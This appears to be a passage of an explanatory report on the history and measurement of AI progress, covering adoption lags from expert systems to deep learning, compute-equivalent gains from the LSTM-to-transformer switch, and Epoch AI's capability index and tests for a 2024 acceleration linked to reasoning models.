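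Durkin (1996), in *Expert systems*, called reports that expert systems were in decline greatly exaggerated and cited survey results showing impressive growth. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, with 97% of the papers dating from 1986 or later. Such lists can keep growing after companies abandon the systems on them, so they don't contradict Gill. Rule-based methods also survived inside other software. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, notes that Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products, where nobody would count it as an expert system.

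Senator's counts of paper titles suggest that applications also lagged behind research when expert systems declined. At a conference that accepted only deployed applications, the words "expert" or "knowledge" appeared in titles up to 12 times among 30 papers in 1989 and 11 times among 16 papers in 1993. By then, expert systems had disappeared from titles at the parent research conference. The numbers are small, but they place the peak in deployed applications several years after researchers had moved on.

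None of these surveys found a majority of companies using expert systems routinely, so symbolic AI has no time to majority in business.

### Statistical methods reach the public

Statistical learning entered products with much less publicity, often as a component that users never saw. Dictation software was the exception, because people could buy it in a shop. James and Janet Baker's Dragon system dates from 1974, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. Their company released a general-purpose dictation program in 1990, but it cost $9,000 and users had to pause between words, according to TechRadar's *The evolution of speech recognition technology*. A version for continuous speech followed in 1997. The next year, Garfinkel's *Enter the Dragon* reported that it was on sale for $99.95 and ran on a new computer that cost less than $2,000. As late as 1995, pundits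 had not expected such a product before 2000.

Accuracy alone can't explain the 23-year wait, since a statistical program decisively won DARPA's contest in 1988, nine years before the continuous version went on sale. Speech Technology Magazine's *Milestones in Speech Technology Past and Future!* emphasises computing power. Large-vocabulary recognition needed special hardware until the mid-1990s, when ordinary computers became fast enough to do it in software.

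Products for easier tasks reached customers sooner. In March 1992 the Los Angeles Times described an AT&T system that would handle many long-distance calls in place of human operators. It had to recognise only a few words, such as "collect", "yes" and "operator", and it passed callers who had trouble to a person. A product can become routine well before the technology is good in general, if its designers choose a narrow task and let a person take over when it fails.

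Early spam filters relied on hand-written lists of suspicious phrases. In 1998 Mehran Sahami and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft described a filter that learned from examples how strongly each word indicated junk mail, then combined the evidence with Bayes' theorem. Mozilla built a filter of this kind into its free email program in 2003, about five years later. Users trained it by marking messages as junk, though few would have known they were using statistical learning.

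Web search has no clear changeover date, because search companies combine many signals and keep the formula secret. Translation is easier to date. Google used the rule-based Systran until 2006, when it introduced its own statistical system for Arabic, and it had replaced Systran for the remaining languages by late 2007. The switch came 16 or 17 years after IBM's first full paper on statistical translation, but only one or two years after Google's system clearly won the 2005 tests.

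### Deep learning behind existing products

In 2012, about a year after Microsoft's researchers published their Switchboard result, Google switched its voice search to deep networks for modelling the sounds of speech. Phone owners did not have to buy or install anything, because the recognition ran on Google's computers. Apple, which already had millions of Siri users, moved Siri's speech recogniser to a neural network in 2014.

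Google Translate began using neural translation in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English, two years after Sutskever and colleagues published their translation network. Neural systems first won most of the WMT translation contest that same year. By November, Google's neural system covered eight languages to and from English, which made up more than a third of all requests. Google published BERT in October 2018. A year later it was applying the model to about one in ten English searches in the United States, and a year after that to almost every search in English.

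These switchovers look fast partly because a single company runs each product, and its engineers can move millions of people to a new method in a week. Adoption across thousands of companies takes longer because each has to make its own decision. Senator found that reports of deployed applications first mentioned large language models in their titles in 2025, when four of nine did so. At the parent conference, the number of research papers with such titles had already risen from 2 in 2023 to 72 in 2024. He also quotes an estimate that 78% of organisations were using AI for at least one function, and another that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The two estimates come from different studies with different definitions, but the overall pattern resembles the one among Butler Cox's members in 1987, when most were trying something and few depended on it.

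### Did the lags get shorter?

The next table gives each lag twice, measured from the first working research system and from the method's clear win on a shared test. For deep learning in speech, the table starts in 2009, when researchers in Toronto had reported good results on a small speech collection. Starting in 2011 would make adoption look faster than it was.

| Method and product | Research system | Clear win | In use or on sale | Years from research system | Years from clear win |
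|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: checking computer orders | Late 1960s | No shared test | 1980 | More than 10 | |
| Statistics: dictation with pauses | 1974 | 1988 | 1990 | 16 | 2 |
| Statistics: continuous dictation | 1974 | 1988 | 1997 | 23 | 9 |
| Statistics: spam filter | 1998 | No shared test | 2003 | 5 | |
| Statistics: Google Translate | 1990 | 2005 | 2006 | 16 | 1 |
| Deep learning: Google voice search | 2009 | 2012 | 2012 | 3 | Under 1 |
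| Deep learning: Siri | 2009 | 2012 | 2014 | 5 | 2 |
| Deep learning: Google Translate | 2014 | 2016 | 2016 | 2 | Under 1 |

Statistical methods took between 5 and 23 years to go from the first research system to adoption, while deep learning took between 2 and 5. The difference is much smaller when counted from the point at which the new method clearly beat the old one. Google put statistical translation into its product about a year after that point and neural translation less than a year after it. Most of the time saved in translation came from a shorter research stage before that point.

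One explanation is that each later method could reuse the data, hardware and customers of the one before. Existing customers seem to matter most. In the quick cases, the new method was added to something people already used, such as a translation website or an email program. R1 fits too, since Digital already had staff checking every order and knew what a correct answer looked like. In the slow case, dictation, companies had to create a market while waiting for cheaper computers. Hardware fits the explanation less well, because Google ran its neural translation system on chips it had designed for neural networks, so that switch also depended on new hardware.

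Another explanation is that the companies doing the research had come to own the products. Google's two-year lead over Apple in speech fits this. But IBM, which sold computers all over the world, had worked on statistical speech recognition since 1972, and in 1992 the Los Angeles Times reported that IBM's technology still hadn't been applied on a broad scale. A small company founded by two former IBM researchers beat IBM to market with continuous dictation, and Digital got R1 from a university. Ownership may save a year or two once a method is ready and affordable, but it didn't help IBM much before then. The two explanations are hard to separate for deep learning, because Google had the researchers, the data and the customers.

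### Patents and other sciences

Patents show when companies expect a method to be worth protecting, which may be years before they sell a product that uses it. The World Intellectual Property Organization's 2019 survey of AI patents, which searched filings for technical terms and classification codes, counted 118 filings on deep learning in 2013 and 2,399 in 2016, a twentyfold rise. Machine learning filings roughly doubled over the same period, from 9,567 to 20,195, so deep learning's share rose from 1% to 12%. The survey's broader category for neural networks had 6,506 filings in 2016, or 32% of the machine learning total. The date of the takeover would therefore depend on which category was used, though neither had reached a majority of machine learning filings by 2016.

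*From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) measured adoption across science by searching the titles and abstracts of publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 AI-related terms. It found 4.9 million matching papers. In the 1990s, these made up less than 2% of papers in every broad domain of science. The share jumped in 2015, three years after AlexNet and at about the time deep learning was taking over AI conferences. Over the whole period, matching papers made up 15% of computer science, 6% of engineering and 3% of medicine. Although most papers in most fields did not use AI, another study cited in the paper found some use of it in more than 98% of 333 research fields by 2021.

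Even the 3% for medicine is a poor measure of deep learning's adoption, because the search terms include linear and logistic regression, which scientists were using long before anyone called them machine learning. Logistic regression appears in 11% of the matching papers, more than any other term, and deep learning in only 4%. The growth after 2015 is more informative than the level, because regression's share of papers was falling while deep learning's rose. Some search terms also had two meanings, so the researchers had to drop "neural network" from their search of neuroscience, where it can mean actual neurons, and "GPT" from pharmacology, where it is a liver enzyme.

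In *SciEvo*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found a larger change among two million papers in an online archive. Each year's 20 most common keywords included an average of 0.31 about machine learning before 2010 and 9.5 from 2015 onwards. But physics and mathematics dominated the archive's keywords in the 1990s, so the change could have come from computer scientists posting more of their papers there, even if no physicist adopted a new method.

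Keyword counts overstate adoption when a term is fashionable and understate it when the term falls out of favour. In 1985 the market research firm INPUT quoted a software manager who predicted that anything with a "slick algorithm" would soon be described as AI. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found no commonly accepted definition of an expert system, and some of the programs called expert systems were very close to ordinary software. Later, some people dropped the fashionable terms. Cutter Information Corp. predicted in 1990 that "knowledge-based systems" would replace "expert systems" as the usual term within the year, and Senator recalls that researchers avoided the term "AI" in funding proposals during the lean years.

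Suppose 20% of companies use rule-based software throughout a decade, and the share of those companies that call it AI rises from a quarter to three quarters and then falls back. A keyword survey would show adoption tripling from 5% to 15% and then falling, although no company had changed its software.

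## How much computing power a new method was worth

Researchers measure a new method's worth by comparing how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations) it and the old method need to reach the same result. If the new method needs a tenth as much, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. This separates the method's effect from that of the faster computers that usually arrived with it, which adoption figures and benchmark scores don't do. The gain is also in the same unit for photographs and text, unlike error rates or BLEU points.

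### Why the gain depends on scale

If the old method needs compute C to reach some result and the new method needs C / f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. The gain is a function of C because the new method may save a different share of the compute in a small training run than in a large one.

For language models the result is usually the loss, which is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, before seeing it. A lower loss is better. Perplexity, the measure that Jelinek's group introduced at IBM, is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely words.

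Loss tends to fall as a power of compute. Suppose the old method has a loss of aC^(−α) and the new one a loss of bC^(−β). If the new method needs compute C′ to match the old one at C, then

b × C′^(−β) = a × C^(−α),

which gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β),

and therefore

f(C) = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

When the two exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. When β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing with compute. For example, if α/β = 0.8 and the two methods do equally well at 10^15 operations, every thousandfold rise in compute from there multiplies the advantage by 1000^0.2, or about four.

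| Compute of the old method | Compute the new method needs | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^15 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 4 |
| 10^21 | 6.3 × 10^19 | 16 |
| 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 63 |

The methods are the same in every row, but the value of switching depends on how much computing power is used. At 10^15 operations there is no reason to switch, and below that the new method would do worse, while at 10^24 operations the same change looks enormous.

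Compute-equivalent gain can be measured only if the old method improves with compute. More compute would not have helped the Georgetown program of 1954 translate a sentence that its six rules didn't cover. No amount of compute would have made it as good as a statistical system, so the gain from the first transition is undefined. Estimates exist only for changes within deep learning.

### From LSTM to transformer

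*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to measure one of those changes. It compares old and new designs trained on the same web text.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see how much worse it gets. They changed one part at a time in a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

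| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Training with the AdamW procedure instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking each word's position | 1.44 |
| A newer function inside each unit | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of the training steps | Under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and they don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the improvements together, multiplying their individual effects predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. For the full step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Estimates that multiply the results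 of separate experiments can therefore be far too high.

Next they trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers, and tuned the size of the training steps separately for each design. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. A transformer without four of the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the difference came from the transformer itself.

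In the formula above, α/β is 0.72, so a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about seven. On the fitted curves, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. Lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 takes about 100 times as much compute with an LSTM, but about 27 times as much with a transformer. Extending the curves to the amounts of compute typical in 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives an efficiency gain of about 77 times.

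Gundlach and colleagues then reconstructed the total gain between 2012 and 2023, at a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The gains multiply together, so each share in the table is the logarithm of one gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
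| Other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The second row is a correction to how researchers divide a larger compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI advised putting most of it into a bigger model. With ten times the compute, their formula gives 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times. The error wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones, so this gain also depends on scale. Together, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed log gain.

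If this holds, it is strong evidence that progress is lumpy. One design change contributed more than everything else combined, and its gain kept growing after it was introduced, from a factor of about 77 at 2017 levels of compute to 352 at 2023 levels.

### Estimates from 44 to 22,000

Other researchers had arrived at a much larger total. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, trained hardly any models themselves. They collected published results for about 231 language models and fitted a formula in which the loss depends on the number of parameters N, the amount of data D and the year of publication Y. Newer methods make a model behave as though it were larger than it is:

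N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)),

where Y₀ is a reference year and α′ is the rate of improvement. Data get a similar term. The best fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. By Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, that compounds to a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

This formula can't show whether progress came in jumps, because it assumes a constant rate of improvement. It also uses the same exponents for every design. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents changed over time or between designs, and those predicted unseen results almost as well. The published data therefore can't distinguish a steady stream of small improvements from a single change that became more valuable as budgets grew. The total may also be biased. Gundlach and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill (2025), who argued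 that newer models tend to be larger and that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

In image recognition, the best-known estimate is that the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known networks and counted the operations each needed to match that accuracy. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, reached the full 44-fold reduction because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs and used half as many operations on each pass. The gain came in five steps, of which GoogLeNet's was the largest. Over the same seven years, chips improved about elevenfold at the traditional pace of Moore's law.

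The figure of 44 depends on details of how the networks were trained. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its builders had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. Smoothing the schedule of training steps often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks by two to four times, with no real effect on their final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown started with AlexNet, so their figure doesn't include whatever AlexNet gained over hand-designed features.

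Eleven years at the pace Hernandez and Brown measured would have given a factor of about 380, still far below 22,000. Part of the remaining difference probably comes from scale. The comparisons all use AlexNet's 2012 performance as the target, which is easy for a later network to match. Gundlach and colleagues find something similar for text. At small scale, their measured gain of 7.9, combined with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, comes to about 76. Their figures reach the thousands only at large scale.

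But they did not train anything at large scale. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, their largest transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 operations, and the 2023 budget is more than 60,000 times that. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the exponents. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter, while still matching the experiments at 10^16 operations, would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. That range includes Ho and colleagues' estimate, but its low end is 45 times smaller than that estimate. The figures also changed between versions of the paper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes gains of about 6, 28 and 91 from an earlier version, while the later one has 7.9, 29 and 77.

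LSTMs may also be better than these estimates suggest. Researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers, but very few tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM because two layers did worse at the sizes they tested, but nobody knows the best design at a thousand times the size. The estimate of the transformer's advantage in 2017 is more reliable than the later totals, because it needs less extrapolation and other estimates are close to it. Ho and colleagues' analysis puts the gain at about 60-fold, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts it at 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

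The reconstruction's main omission is data. Researchers can't easily compare two collections of training text by loss, because each makes a model better at text like its own. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided this problem by scoring models on ten sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. They combined the public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. At 10^19 operations, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer designs a gain of 3.7. All these designs came after the transformer, so the result doesn't contradict the transformer's large share before 2019, but it suggests that the 88% would be lower if the total included data. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at no more than 3 and left it out of their total because it was too uncertain.

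The measured gain also depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers with a feature called mixture of experts, which runs only part of the network on each word. The efficiency of this series rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at twice the baseline when measured against ordinary transformers. Researchers who keep using an old baseline can therefore report rapid algorithmic progress for years after the last new idea.

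Frequent comparisons reduce the problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, a gain of 3.3. If the company tested the 2026 methods with the 2025 budget, it might find a gain of 2.5. The extra compute inflates the gain by about a third, a small amount because the budget only tripled between the comparisons.

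### Perplexity around 2017

The perplexity scores that Ho and colleagues collected show no clear jump in language model performance around 2017, although we might expect one if transformers were 77 times as efficient as LSTMs that year. The best scores were already improving before transformers arrived and kept improving afterwards. The trend may have steepened by a factor of less than two, but a switch between test texts could explain even that.

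One reason is that compute was growing so fast. Gundlach and colleagues take it to have grown about 4.1-fold a year for notable models. At that rate, a gain of 77 is worth

ln(77) / ln(4.1) = 4.34 / 1.41 ≈ 3.1 years,

and less if we also count the other improvements researchers were making each year. To reach the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial, a new method would have needed a gain of 4.1^10, or about 1.3 million. In a field that moves this quickly, even a very good idea produces a modest discontinuity.

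Some of the transformer's gain came before 2017 and some after it. Its central operation, the weighted sum over words, had by then been part of some LSTM translation systems for about three years, and researchers took another year or two to build large language models from transformers alone. Scores from different papers are also noisy, and could hide a jump equal to about a year of progress.

The perplexity of OpenAI's models began falling much faster in February 2026. This change of rate was far larger than any visible when transformers arrived, and it did not coincide with a famous new design. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models since 2022, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration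 in pretraining loss*. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The later rate is based on less than a year of models from one company, tested on one kind of text.

### What AlexNet owed to hardware and data

Compute-equivalent gain is harder to apply to AlexNet, because its rivals used little compute and would not have gained much from more. We can still ask how much of its success came from a new idea. Its basic design was already more than twenty years old. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, to read handwritten digits. That network had about 10,000 parameters and learned from about 7,300 images, while AlexNet had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million photographs.

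Graphics processors made a network of that size practical. They were designed for video games and do many simple calculations at once, which suits a network that repeats the same operation across an image. On a processor twenty times slower, AlexNet's week of training would have taken more than four months, and the team could hardly have tried several versions between contests. The ImageNet photographs were just as important, because a network with 60 million parameters can memorise a small collection.

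However, other teams could also get the chips, and every contestant had the same photographs. The Toronto team's best rival was still almost ten percentage points behind. Training techniques had also improved since 1989. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network in 2022 at its original size and cut its error rate by 60% with modern training techniques alone.

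When several inputs are all necessary, the share of credit each one gets depends partly on how we count. Suppose the network design, the chips and the photographs together cut the error by 9 points, but would have achieved nothing if any one were missing. Whichever we add last then gets credit for all 9 points, and averaging over the six possible orders gives each of them 3. This average is called the Shapley value, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used it for later progress in image recognition. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, they credited algorithms with 25% to 70% of the gains, compute with 30% to 55% and data with 10% to 30%.

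A cleaner test would run old methods on new computers and new methods on old ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this in 2020 for programs that check whether a logical formula can be true (Ho and colleagues also report the result). Programs from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019, so twenty years of improvements to the programs helped about as much as twenty years of improvements to hardware. Nobody has published an equally complete test of this kind for AlexNet and the systems it beat.

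### Training compute before and after 2010

Training compute began to grow faster at about the time deep learning became the dominant approach. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of more than a hundred notable systems since the 1950s. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with the fall in hardware prices. Afterwards it doubled about every six months. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 64-fold increase and the second a millionfold one. They also found a separate group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time.

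Hernandez and Brown cite an even faster rise in compute for the largest training runs, 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by a 25-fold improvement in algorithms to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, about four fifths of that came from compute and one fifth from better algorithms. Chips improved much too slowly to explain the rise in compute, so most of it must have come from people buying more chips and using them for longer.

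New methods deserve part of the credit for the extra compute, even if inputs appear to have mattered far more than ideas. Companies only spend heavily on training if the method keeps improving with more compute. Hand-designed features gave them little reason to, because people had fixed most of the system in advance and only a small part learned. Deep networks, and transformers even more, made the spending worthwhile. An accounting that treats inputs and ideas as independent can't show how much of the credit belongs to the methods.

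Better methods may account for a larger share of AI progress in recent years than they did before. Kaplan (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said on the same day that better training methods let models do more with the same compute or even less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Outside Anthropic, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* combines benchmarks to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

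In *backslashN's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the limit of 10^26 operations includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. A commenter there pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is compatible with the rest of the statement, because a company needs compute to find better methods as well as to train the model it sells. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that many improvements show their value only at scale, and if so, finding them requires large experiments.

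### How steady progress can produce a jump

A record can jump even when nothing behind it has changed suddenly. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is an example, and one of the ten largest jumps in AI Impacts' collection. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly only a few hundred feet, but it flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

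Planes then improved in both speed and range, but this did not affect the Atlantic crossing record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. In 1919 Alcock and Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of progress in aircraft speed changed the record all at once.

This jump happened because planes were improving faster than ships, and a threshold kept planes out of the record until well after they had become faster. Without the threshold, planes would have taken the record as soon as they matched ships' speed, and the record would have started to rise faster without jumping.

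For language models, the loss has no such threshold, because anyone can train a transformer of any size and compare it with an LSTM. Once a steeper curve crosses a shallower one, the best score at each level of compute follows the steeper curve, so the rate of progress changes but the score doesn't jump. This fits the perplexity record around 2017. AlexNet is closer to the transatlantic case. Neural networks had been improving for years on digits and other small images, but they could not compete on large photographs until there were enough labelled examples and fast enough chips. The jump that followed was worth only a few years of progress, so either the wait was short or the earlier progress was slow.

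The way a test is scored can also create a threshold. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake spoils the result, a program that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of the tasks. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Accuracy per step rises only a few points at a time, but someone who sees only the completed tasks will report a breakthrough.

When a jump depends on crossing a threshold, it is easier to predict by tracking the quantity that has to cross it. An observer in 1915 who plotted the range of aircraft could have estimated when they would cross the ocean, and could have estimated the size of the jump from their speed. The liner records would not have helped. For a new AI method, the equivalent evidence is how much its results improve with larger training runs, compared with the method in use. This evidence is expensive to collect because a method that improves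 faster with scale may look no better, or even worse, in the small experiments that most researchers can afford.

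## Measuring a shift across many benchmarks at once

The latest candidate for a paradigm shift is the move to reasoning models, which companies have trained since 2024 to work through intermediate steps before answering. Few outsiders can afford to retrain such models at many sizes, so most estimates of their effect start from published test scores. A single test rarely covers enough years to measure a shift. Programs had little room left to improve on ImageNet after five years, and tests for language models often stay useful for only one or two. Newer tests can't distinguish between older models, which all fail them. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

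### One scale for models and tests

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with both problems by putting models and tests on the same scale. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI likens it to chess ratings, which websites give to puzzles as well as to players. Each model m has an ability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. The expected score is

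score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b))).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Solving for ability gives

C_m = D_b + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α_b.

Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 0.1, and we set the difficulty of the easy one at 130. An old model gets 50% on the easy test, so its ability is also 130. It gets 12% on the hard test, which must therefore have a difficulty of

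130 − ln(0.12 / 0.88) / 0.1 ≈ 150.

A new model has taken only the hard test and scored 73%. Its ability is

150 + ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 0.1 ≈ 160.

| | Ability | Easy test (difficulty 130) | Hard test (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 130 | 50% | 12% |
| New model | 160 | 95% (predicted) | 73% |

We can predict the new model's score on a test it never took because the old model took both tests. The example also shows why a scale like this stays useful after a test becomes too easy. The gain from 130 to 160 adds 45 percentage points on the easy test, but the next 30 points of ability, from 160 to 190, would add only 5.

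If the new model later took the easy test and got 88%, that score alone would put its ability at 150, rather than the 160 estimated from the hard test. Such conflicts are common in real data, so a program looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. Epoch AI's researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They gave the program no release dates or compute figures, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

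### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which drew on 41 benchmarks according to its *Overview*. The unit is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

The number of index points a model must gain to raise its score on a test depends on the test's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty of about 145. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but only about 13 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end of the scale gives little information about ability.

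A single number can't describe every skill. In the 2025 paper, Anthropic's models did better on a programming test than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that used images. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's operations. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

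### Finding a break in the trend

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested for a change in the rate of progress using only the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the change, fitted two straight lines that met at each date, and chose the date with the smallest total squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, with fitted progress of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after.

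Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers compared the models using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The model with a break scored better on both. When they repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamplings of the records, it scored better 90% of the time on one criterion and about 80% of the time on the other.

Two other analyses of the same kind of data give similar ratios.

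| Data | Rate before | Rate after | Date of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 benchmarks, to late 2025 | About 8 points a year | About 16 | April 2024, estimated |
| Index extended back to December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 8 April 2024, estimated |
| Index from GPT-4 to June 2026 | 6 | 14 | September 2024, assumed |

The first row comes from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, with its rates of 0.352 and 0.689 converted to index points. *Rosetta Stone* also tested its method on artificial data with no acceleration, and the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so a break found this way is a reason to investigate further. The real data showed a 1.95-fold acceleration, just under the paper's alarm threshold of a doubling.

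The estimated date makes it harder to attribute the break to reasoning models. The 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

The method itself may explain the gap. It forces the two lines to meet, so if progress jumped in September 2024 and then continued at a faster rate, the best-fitting bend would come too early. The third row of the table avoids this by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On Epoch AI's figures, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other and rises at 14.2 points a year, compared with 6.4. Extended backwards, the lines cross

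4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) ≈ 0.6 years

earlier, in about February 2024. A method that allowed no jump would probably have placed the break near there, even if nothing had changed until September.

But non-reasoning models had also started improving faster. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, notes that the faster trend in METR's measurements began months before o1-preview and includes several non-reasoning models. (METR measures how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time.) Epoch AI's scores show the same pattern. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5 almost a year later. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The non-reasoning average of 6 points a year therefore combines a flat year with a fast one. Reasoning models have improved more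 than twice as fast as that average, but only about a quarter faster than non-reasoning models did in their last year at or near the front. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the second comparison is rough.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the explanation differently. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the test. On the index, METR's measure and a combined mathematics score, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with a one-off jump between them and a rate two to three times as fast afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data can't rule out a gradual change.

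### Whether any single release was a jump

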